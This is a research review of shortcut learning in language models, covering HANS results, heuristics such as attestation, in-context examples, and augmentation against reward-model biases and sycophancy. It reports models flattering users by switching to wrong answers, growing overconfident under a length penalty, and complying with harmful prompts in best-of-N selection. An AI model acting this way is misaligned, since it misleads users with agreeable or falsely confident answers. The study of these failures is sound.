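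On question answering, filtering lowered accuracy everywhere. The researchers kept only the tenth of the questions that were hardest for models to answer from the passage alone, so some of the loss may come from having less data. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, filtered sets gave lower accuracy on unfamiliar images than random sets of the same size. Extra datasets helped question answering far more than any other remedy, with a gain of almost 10 points, while augmentation made almost no difference.

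### Larger and better pretrained models

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, the large version of BERT 71.4%, and the large version of RoBERTa 77.1%. Changing the model therefore helped about as much as the best training methods helped BERT. Similarly, in Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 results, RoBERTa without any remedy beat BERT with the best remedy they tried.

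Pretraining seems to help by letting models make better use of the counterexamples in the training data, as Tu and colleagues showed by removing those counterexamples. This may also explain why pretraining helps more with some heuristics than with others. Of the 727 counterexamples they counted in MNLI, 85% concern lexical overlap, where RoBERTa's advantage over BERT was also largest.

Pretraining did little to improve scores on PAWS. Tu and colleagues trained models to recognize paraphrases using questions from the website Quora, then tested them on PAWS questions with swapped words. A network with no pretraining scored 40.6%, and the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%.

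Training on several related datasets at once helped more. It raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa. For NLI, it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2%, with almost all of the gain on overlap cases, but did not help RoBERTa. The extra datasets did not work mainly by supplying counterexamples. When the researchers removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 727 counterexamples from MNLI, one of the extra datasets, lowered it only to 44.3%, about as much as removing random pairs did.

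Size alone is not enough for a model to do well on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tests a model with 530 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the large BERT. It scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one, and 73.2% with several. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% with examples.

Better data can still add a lot to a strong model, as WANLI did for the large RoBERTa.

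### When pretraining can and cannot help

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a model handle new kinds of input but does not correct a bias in its training data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression. If the training inputs vary only in certain directions, the learned weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to those directions)

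where w* depends only on the training data and w₀ is the starting weights, which pretraining can supply. The starting point therefore affects predictions only for inputs that differ from the training data in some new direction. Where the training data already determine an answer, even a biased one, pretraining changes nothing.

Their experiments on images mostly fit this. When they added a colored tint that predicted the label in training but not in the test, pretrained models were hardly more robust than expected from their ordinary accuracy. When only the test images had tints, pretraining helped substantially. Among 55 pretrained models, the largest benefit on a new set of photographs much like the training images was 1.8 points, while some models gained far more on sketches.

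HANS looks like an exception because RoBERTa does better on it than BERT, even though the overlap heuristic comes from a bias in MNLI. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider Tu and colleagues' explanation consistent with their own. MNLI contains counterexamples to the heuristic, but they look different from HANS sentences, so a model has to generalize from them to a new kind of text.

If pretraining and debiasing fix different problems, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with Deep Feature Reweighting, a 2022 debiasing method by Kirichenko and colleagues. The method keeps a trained model's internal features and retrains only the last layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Using it against the overlap heuristic would require knowing about the heuristic, because the groups would be entailed and non-entailed pairs with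 and without complete overlap. On satellite photographs from different years and regions, pretraining and last-layer retraining each improved robustness, mostly on different images, and combining them worked best.

Last-layer retraining can use only information that reaches the last layer. This could make it less effective on subject-object swaps, because Denning and colleagues found little information about who did what to whom in the hidden units of BERT and three other models.

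A pretrained model may also need only a small set of unbiased examples. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender to predict hair color. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on 64 pictures of women, half of them copies with the hair color edited. The resulting model had high accuracy and was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Models without pretraining needed many more edited pictures to reach similar accuracy. Minimal edits have worked less well for NLI, where a single edit rarely changes everything that determines the label.

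## Do current large language models still use inference heuristics?

Large language models still use inference heuristics, although larger and better pretrained models make better use of the few counterexamples in their training data. On HANS, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, rejects nearly all the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, while ordinary BERT rejects 28%. But GPT-4 still accepts many invalid subsequence and constituent inferences, and large models also use heuristics that HANS does not test.

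Leading commercial models newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, appear to have no published HANS scores. Papers that still use HANS mostly test small models, such as Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT, which got 9.5% of the non-entailed overlap cases right. Evidence about newer models comes from other tests.

### NLI datasets and large models

Developers of large models rarely report NLI results. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the old NLI datasets are still informative. They used six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion parameters, none yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a sentence pair with lettered answers and counted the letter it assigned the highest probability as its answer.

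The models had poor accuracy on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI when the prompt contained no examples. A single solved example raised accuracy substantially, and the gains leveled off at around ten examples. One example can hardly teach a model to reason, so much of the initial failure probably came from confusion about the task or the answer format. Larger models did better, reaching 80% to 90% on some datasets but never more than 70% on ANLI.

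The errors that remain on MNLI are weak evidence about whether models use heuristics. Madaan and colleagues read 40 pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise was that the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis was that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign best. Of 100 people, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction. The model also chose entailment, which counted as an error because the MNLI label is neutral. On a set of MNLI pairs with 100 human labels each, the model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% when the researchers scored it against the majority label instead of the original one.

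HANS has clearer answers, but Madaan and colleagues report only overall accuracy on it.

### HANS results by heuristic

Two other papers give separate results for entailed and non-entailed pairs. For *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) put eight MNLI pairs in the prompt and asked whether each HANS hypothesis was definitely true. For *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked for one of the three NLI labels, with and without examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, with fine-tuned BERT's average over 100 runs for comparison. O, S and C stand for overlap, subsequence and constituent.

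| Model | Prompt | Entailed: O | S | C | Non-entailed: O | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 96 | 99 | 99 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | No examples (Yuan) | 97 | 96 | 97 | 100 | 74 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | Eight examples (Mueller) | 94 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| PaLM, 540B | Eight examples (Mueller) | 94 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| Llama 2, 70B | Eight examples (Mueller) | 84 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 78 | 27 |
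| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No examples (Yuan) | 70 | 59 | 68 | 84 | 58 | 40 |

Current models have largely stopped using the overlap heuristic. Most of them still accept the overlap pairs that are entailed, so the change isn't simply due to answering "entailment" less often. The other two heuristics persist. BERT showed a similar pattern after training on subject-object inversions, when it also did worst on pairs whose shared words stay in the same order.

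GPT-4 got 80% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right in one paper and 49% in the other, so the two papers differ on how bad the problem is. Mueller and colleagues used only 100 pairs for each heuristic and label, but the standard error would still be about 5 points, so chance cannot explain the 31-point gap. The wording of the question, the examples and the version of GPT-4 could each contribute.

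GPT-4o does not seem to have closed the gap between MNLI and HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS overall, but does not give its accuracy on each half of HANS.

Yuan and colleagues also altered MNLI pairs, much as the stress tests described earlier did. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis, and to 67.4% when they added repeated phrases such as "and red is red" at various places. These additions are supposed to be always true and so leave the label unchanged. One of the negated phrases, about history never changing, is not always true, so a few of the errors may be defensible. Even so, the 31-point drop suggests that an irrelevant negation still influences the model's answer.

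### Could the models have seen HANS in training?

HANS has been public since 2019, so a model's good score on it could partly reflect memorization. Mueller and colleagues asked the GPT models whether they had seen the grammar datasets used in the same paper, and the responses did not indicate that they had. Google's chatbot Bard responded that it had seen datasets like HANS. These responses are weak evidence because models often describe their own training inaccurately.

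Madaan and colleagues checked more directly by training two Llama-style models from scratch and searching the training text for any sequence of eight tokens that also occurs in a test example. They found almost no matches for HANS, but the search covered only Meta's own mixture of text and would miss new sentences built from the same thirty templates. The scores are also some evidence against wholesale memorization, because a model that had memorized the answers should not fail half of the constituent cases.

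Newly written sentences avoid the problem. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In an invented example, "The mouse the cat chased escaped", a reader can guess who chased whom without working out the grammar, but the same guess is wrong for "The cat the mouse chased escaped". A model that relies on plausibility should do worse on the implausible sentences.

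Claude still used an inference heuristic, relying on how plausible a sentence was, when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. At the highest of six levels of complexity, it got 80.9% of the easy questions right for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. With reasoning, the figures rose to 94.6% and 91.9%, nearly eliminating the difference. On hard questions, reasoning raised accuracy from below 20% to about 60% for both kinds of sentence. Reasoning did not reduce the reliance on plausibility in Gemini or DeepSeek, which gained more on the plausible sentences.

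### Heuristics that come from pretraining

HANS sentences are about unnamed people, such as "the lawyer", so a model cannot know in advance whether a hypothesis is true. Most real text concerns people, places and things that the model has read about. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied two heuristics that could result:

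- Attestation: the model answers "entailment" when its training text supports the hypothesis, whatever the premise says.
- Relative frequency: the model answers "entailment" when the premise's verb phrase is rarer than the hypothesis's.

They used the Levy/Holt dataset, in which the premise and hypothesis share two names and differ in the verb phrase. They chose 1,784 pairs from sets where the inference works in only one direction, as when defeating a team implies playing it but not the reverse. Half of the pairs were entailments. They tested LLaMA (65 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and PaLM (540 billion), giving each model four worked examples in the prompt.

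The researchers could not search the training data, so they asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and used its answer to judge whether the hypothesis was attested. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that suited the same names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The hypothesis stays the same but the correct answer becomes "non-entailment", so any remaining link between attestation and the model's answer is hard to justify.

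GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. These answers were all counted as errors, but some were correct, since in a manual check 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis. LLaMA and PaLM had no training beyond pretraining, so the bias does not depend on instruction tuning.

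Names seem to trigger the recall. With the original names, GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the true entailments. This fell to 75.7% when the researchers replaced the names with placeholders like "location X", to 66.5% with random rare names and to 55.3% with random common ones. The replacements don't change whether the inference is valid. LLaMA and PaLM also recognized fewer entailments with common names than with rare ones.

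To test the frequency heuristic, McKenna and colleagues counted how often each verb phrase appeared in Google's collection of books from 1950 to 2019. They kept the random premises and replaced names with placeholders so that the models could not recall facts. LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the verb phrase in the premise was rarer than the one in the hypothesis, GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely.

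They also divided the original pairs by whether each heuristic gave the right answer. On the scale below, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

| Model | Attestation: heuristic right | Attestation: heuristic wrong | Frequency: heuristic right | Frequency: heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

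Attestation matters far more. Where it predicts the wrong answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 do little better than guessing. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller test, with an F1 score of 85.1 where attestation predicted the right answer and 67.6 where it predicted the wrong one. Always answering "entailment" would score 70.3 and 62.0 on these two sets, so GPT-4's advantage over that strategy shrank from about 15 points to 6.

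Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. With random premises, its error rate fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% for hypotheses that were not attested. Replacing names with placeholders worked better, raising LLaMA's score from 8.1 to 34.4 on examples where attestation gives the wrong answer. But the placeholders widened the average gap for the frequency heuristic from 10 to 16 points, apparently because the models then relied more on the verbs.

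*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) does nearly the opposite of using placeholders. It has the model generate factual variants of the question, then uses the answers to those variants as evidence about the original.

### Can examples in the prompt mislead a model?

A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt. Large models often learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Mueller and colleagues tested this kind of learning with examples that fit two different rules.

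In one task, the model had to turn a statement into a question. The eight examples were like "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", which becomes a question when "have" moves to the front. A model could learn to move the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct, or simply the first auxiliary in the sentence. The test used sentences like "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where only moving the main verb's auxiliary gives the right question.

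Eight of the ten models learned to handle sentences like the examples, but their accuracy on the test sentences varied widely. Size did not explain the differences well. Models pretrained on more computer code tended to do better, and the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In most errors, the models moved whichever auxiliary was not negated, which matched neither of the two expected rules. They did this even though half of the verbs in the examples were negated. This shortcut must have come from pretraining, and the examples were not enough to override it.

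Ordinary MNLI examples in the prompt can have a large effect on HANS accuracy. The table shows Yuan and colleagues' results, averaged over the three heuristics. Each cell gives accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs. In the last two columns, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | No examples | Three MNLI examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, three examples |
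|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4 / 84.5 | 94.0 / 87.5 | 96.0 / 85.1 | 95.1 / 84.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 82.6 / 64.5 | 95.0 / 53.4 | 69.6 / 69.9 | 85.0 / 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 / 60.8 | 93.8 / 23.8 | 73.1 / 57.3 | 86.2 / 50.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 68.8 / 43.1 | 99.8 / 2.8 | 72.0 / 46.6 | 75.0 / 52.9 |

With three examples, Llama 2 behaved almost exactly as the heuristics predict. Yuan and colleagues conclude that examples increase reliance on shortcuts and that reasoning reduces it. But much of the change is in how often the models answer "entailment". When the researchers added examples, average accuracy across entailment and non-entailment pairs fell by only 4 to 5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and rose slightly for Gemini and GPT-4. Llama 2 was not good at telling the two kinds of pair apart even without examples.

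The same caution applies to their finding that larger models rely more on shortcuts. With three examples, accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 56% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 3% for the largest. But the smallest model also got only 59% of the entailed pairs right, so it was close to guessing. A model has to be able to follow a task fairly well before it can apply a heuristic consistently.

Mueller and colleagues found that reasoning lowered average accuracy across the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS for nine of the ten models. The reasoning in each prompt example was a short description of the grammar, naming the subject, object and verb of both sentences. GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from 64% to 58%, and Llama 2's from 68% to 51%. The original GPT-3's fell from 82% to 2%, while its accuracy on entailed pairs rose from 56% to 99%.

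The two papers asked for different kinds of reasoning, which may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues let the models analyze each pair in their own way, or gave them sample analyses by GPT-4. The other paper used a fixed list of subjects and objects, which doesn't show how to get from the grammar to an answer and leaves out words like "if" and "unless", on which many constituent cases depend. Neither experiment used models trained to reason at length, such as those that did well on the nested sentences.

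### Counterexamples in the prompt

MNLI examples rarely contradict the heuristics. Putting counterexamples in the prompt would be closer to augmentation, and Min, Yang and Wein came close to doing this with GPT-4o. They gave it five random examples from the HANS training set, which comes from the same templates as the test set and is half non-entailments. GPT-4o scored 82% both with and without these examples.

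BERT, by contrast, reached 100% after training on 30,000 such pairs. Five examples can illustrate at most five of the thirty templates, and GPT-4o apparently did not generalize from them to the rest. Opposite changes in the two halves could also have offset each other in the overall score.

Min, Yang and Wein had more success when they instead gave GPT-4o a text diagram of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams made small differences between sentences more prominent, so GPT-4o rejected more pairs on both datasets. This helps on HANS, where models tend to accept too many pairs, but hurts when a valid hypothesis is worded differently from the premise.

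Examples helped far more in a test of formal logic. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on a common fallacy, inferring "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". On one set of these problems, GPT-4o correctly rejected the inference 30% of the time with no examples, 85% when it wrote out its reasoning and 95% with a few solved examples. Not every model benefited, and one scored under 2% even with examples. The paper reports identical results for a second fallacy, which may be a copying error.

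The difference may arise because the logic examples clarify the question. In conversation, "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn" usually suggests no payment otherwise, so people often treat such statements as working in both directions. A few examples can show that the task calls for strict logic, but they cannot supply a different analysis for each of thirty sentence patterns. The figures also cover only invalid inferences, so part of the gain may come from a bias towards answering "non-entailment".

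### Fine-tuning large models on augmented data

Training data that removes one shortcut can strengthen another in large models, as it did in BERT. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) fine-tuned four newer models on pairs of counterfactual statements with valid inferences. Such data should discourage a model from relying on remembered facts, and Cheng and others reported in an earlier paper that it improved inference and reduced hallucination.

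The researchers then tested the models on Levy/Holt, split by whether the frequency heuristic gives the right answer. They scored the models by AUC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates entailments from non-entailments.

| Model | Heuristic right: before | After | Heuristic wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
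| Mistral, 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

On average, scores rose by 9 points on cases where the heuristic works and did not change on cases where it fails. Someone looking only at the overall score would conclude that the intervention worked.

The training data explains this result. In its entailed pairs, the hypothesis's verbs are nearly six times as frequent as the premise's, whereas in MNLI they are only about 5% more frequent. The link partly reflects language itself, since a specific verb usually implies a more general one, as "whisper" implies "talk", and general verbs are more common. In the dictionary database WordNet, the general verb of each pair was about three times as frequent as the specific one. Counterfactual names and facts do not change this pattern. Earlier experiments suggest that, to break it, the data would also need valid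 inferences to rarer verbs and invalid ones to more common verbs.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used data augmentation to address a different failure, called the reversal curse. A model fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B, though it usually can if the statement is in its prompt. They therefore had a model draw the inferences in context and added them to the fine-tuning data.

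They generated these additions in two ways. In the local method, the model received one sentence at a time and wrote rephrasings and reversals of it, guided by examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global method, it received the whole training set along with one document, and wrote everything that followed from combining them. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original and generated text.

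One dataset described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". For the tested celebrities, the name always came before the description in training. At test time, the model was given the description and had to pick the right name from four. Ordinary fine-tuning gave almost 0% accuracy, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always preferred names that had appeared at the end of a sentence in training. With the added inferences, accuracy was close to 100%, about the same as when the model had the whole dataset in its prompt.

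The other datasets used made-up words, so that the model could not draw on what it already knew:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Whole dataset in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparisons | Weakest | Somewhat better | Much better |
| Simple syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Reversals and syllogisms in a larger body of facts | Above chance | Better | Better, often the best |
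| Categories with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly better | Still difficult |

In the last row, the training text gives only the larger group that a category belongs to, and the model has to infer everything else. Having the information in the prompt hardly helped with these questions, so a model generating data in the same way would probably miss many of the inferences too. In preliminary experiments on an invented mathematical procedure, the added data also helped the model apply familiar rules in new combinations.

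These results come from one model and artificial text, and they do not show that Gemini learned to reverse statements in general. The generated data probably contained many of the reversed statements used in the test, in which case the fine-tuned model only had to recall them. In the celebrity dataset, the original training data already described a second group of celebrities in both orders. Those examples did not help the model reverse the facts about the first group, but augmentation that covered those facts did.

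## Does augmentation remove shortcuts learned from human preferences?

Developers often train chat models to give answers people prefer, and preference data contains shortcuts like those in MNLI. Augmentation has made the models that predict these preferences less sensitive to length and other surface properties. Synthetic examples have also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. But some of the added data caused overcorrection, and reducing one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence that the other kinds have also been reduced.

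### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Its training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person (or sometimes another language model) has chosen as better. In the usual design, the model gives each answer a score r, and the scores determine the predicted preference:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

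If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the reward model assigns an 88% probability to a person preferring A. Training the reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Developers then train a chat model to produce high-scoring answers, or have it write N answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection).

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, trained on a collection of 700,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answer was longer in around 60% of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from another collection. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

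Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so length correlates with the preferred label just as word overlap correlates with entailment in NLI. The correlation is weaker than in MNLI but affects far more of the data, because two answers nearly always differ in length, while few MNLI pairs have complete overlap. Length is also harder to classify as spurious, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

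Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models use these properties by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one property at a time. Four reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, so the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vague claims.

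Reward models also favor agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on MMLU multiple-choice questions that they had judged correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 22% to 55% of cases.

### RRM: answers to other prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, robust reward model training (RRM), relies on the fact that length and formatting stay the same when an answer is moved to a different prompt, while its relevance does not. For each training example, a program picks two other examples at random. This gives six answers, two written for the prompt and four written for other prompts, which can form fifteen pairs:

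| Answers in the pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 (the original) | The answer people chose |
| One written for this prompt | 8 | The answer written for this prompt |
| Neither written for this prompt | 6 | Tie |

With augmentation, if the prompt is about eggs, a short answer about boiling eggs beats a long, neatly formatted one about tax law. If neither answer is about eggs, they tie regardless of length.

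Most of the fourteen new pairs are easy, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them. They kept the pairs for which the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, counting 0.5 as correct for a tie. With the originals, this made 2.4 million examples.

Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. With augmentation, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning and from 97.8% to 96.5% on ordinary chat.

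The next table shows the effect on the chat model's answers. Win rates are against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. DPO here means training the chat model on pairs of its own answers that the reward model had ranked. ODIN is an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

| Reward model | Used for | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
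|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

With DPO, the raw win rate rose by only 2 points, so most of the 19-point gain in the length-controlled rate comes from giving about equally good answers in fewer words. Removing a length shortcut should have this effect. The ties made almost no difference.

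The added pairs do not strictly rule out the shortcut, because the original pairs are still in the training data and their chosen answers are usually longer. A reward model could fit all the pairs by scoring relevant answers above irrelevant ones, then scoring the longer of two relevant answers higher.

A test with a planted shortcut suggests that the model learned more than this. Before training, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers. They then added it at random to new answers and had each reward model pick the best. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did, even though all the answers were relevant. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a separate project, also found this kind of augmentation effective.

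### Crome: changing one quality at a time

RRM's new pairs mostly teach relevance, which is only one part of quality. Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed at Google DeepMind, also teaches other parts:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy.
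2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The better version is labeled as preferred.
3. A program attaches an unrelated question to pairs of answers, both new and original, and labels them as ties.
4. The researchers keep the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The second step produces minimal edits like those in counterfactually augmented data. An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, however, and the third step is meant to correct for this. With an unrelated question, the clarity no longer matters, so the remaining difference in length should not affect the score. For tied pairs, training minimizes

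−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the function that turns it into a probability. This is smallest when the scores are equal. Nobody has to list the shortcuts in advance.

All three reward models below use the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and process both answers together. They were trained on UltraFeedback, a smaller preference dataset. The RewardBench figures are averages over three runs. reWordBench is an altered version of RewardBench, with changes such as typos, paraphrases and the phrase "and true is true" from the NLI stress tests.

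| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (same source as training) | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench average | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

The gains appear only on data from sources other than the training data's, so a test set similar to the training data would not have shown them. Crome gained 13 points on the altered examples, but about half of that reflects better accuracy in general, since it also gained 7 points on the unaltered ones.

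Crome beat RRM by 1 to 6 points on the RewardBench average in all six combinations of base model and reward-model design, but did worse on difficult chat in three of them. The quality of the rewrites also matters. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect on answers through best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks one of N answers. When the reward models picked from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. On harmful prompts, Crome's choice complied 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary reward model's. With two answers to choose from, the rates were 32.2% and 32.8%. Choosing from more answers made the results less safe under both reward models, though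 less so under Crome.

### Overcorrection and replacement shortcuts

To target specific shortcuts, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given property, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering the RewardBench average. Disagreement fell by 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length.

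It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophantic answers less than people did, so the added pairs made the models favor both too little. Each property was tested on only 100 pairs, so chance may explain part of these increases. But the design also encourages them, because the new examples show the property only in losing answers, which teaches a model to penalize it instead of ignoring it.

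Correcting one shortcut can also shift a model to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using a length penalty rather than augmentation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every hundred tokens. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Expressing doubt takes words, which the penalty discourages, and reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident.

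MMLU accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. This holds even if the evaluators know the true quality of every answer, because a newly trained model will write different answers. They propose using the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then checking the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published methods, and none had enough reported evidence to establish that a bias was gone.

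By this standard, RewardBench and reWordBench scores are not enough to judge RRM or Crome. Liu and colleagues' measurements of trained models are more informative, but they cover length and overall quality, not confidence or agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, so a reward model that stops favoring long answers might favor agreeable ones more. In the length-penalty experiment, though, sycophancy did not change significantly.

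### Synthetic examples against sycophancy

Correcting reward models would not remove all sycophancy, because some of it has other sources. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training against a reward model increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference training reduced one form of sycophancy in two of three model families. In the third, OLMo 3, the largest increase came from a later stage of reinforcement learning.

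In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead trained the chat model itself. They turned labeled examples from 17 datasets, six of them for NLI, into claims such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment", and made false claims by adding "not". In each prompt, an invented professor of linguistics agrees or disagrees with a claim and asks the model whether it is true. The professors agree with some true and some false claims and disagree with others of each kind, so the data contains all four combinations of the target and spurious features.

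The researchers started with 100,000 examples. They tested each model on the claims without the professor's opinion and removed those it got wrong. They reasoned that a model that cannot tell whether a claim is true cannot learn that truth is independent of the opinion, and may learn to answer at random. They then fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, mixing in some ordinary instruction data.

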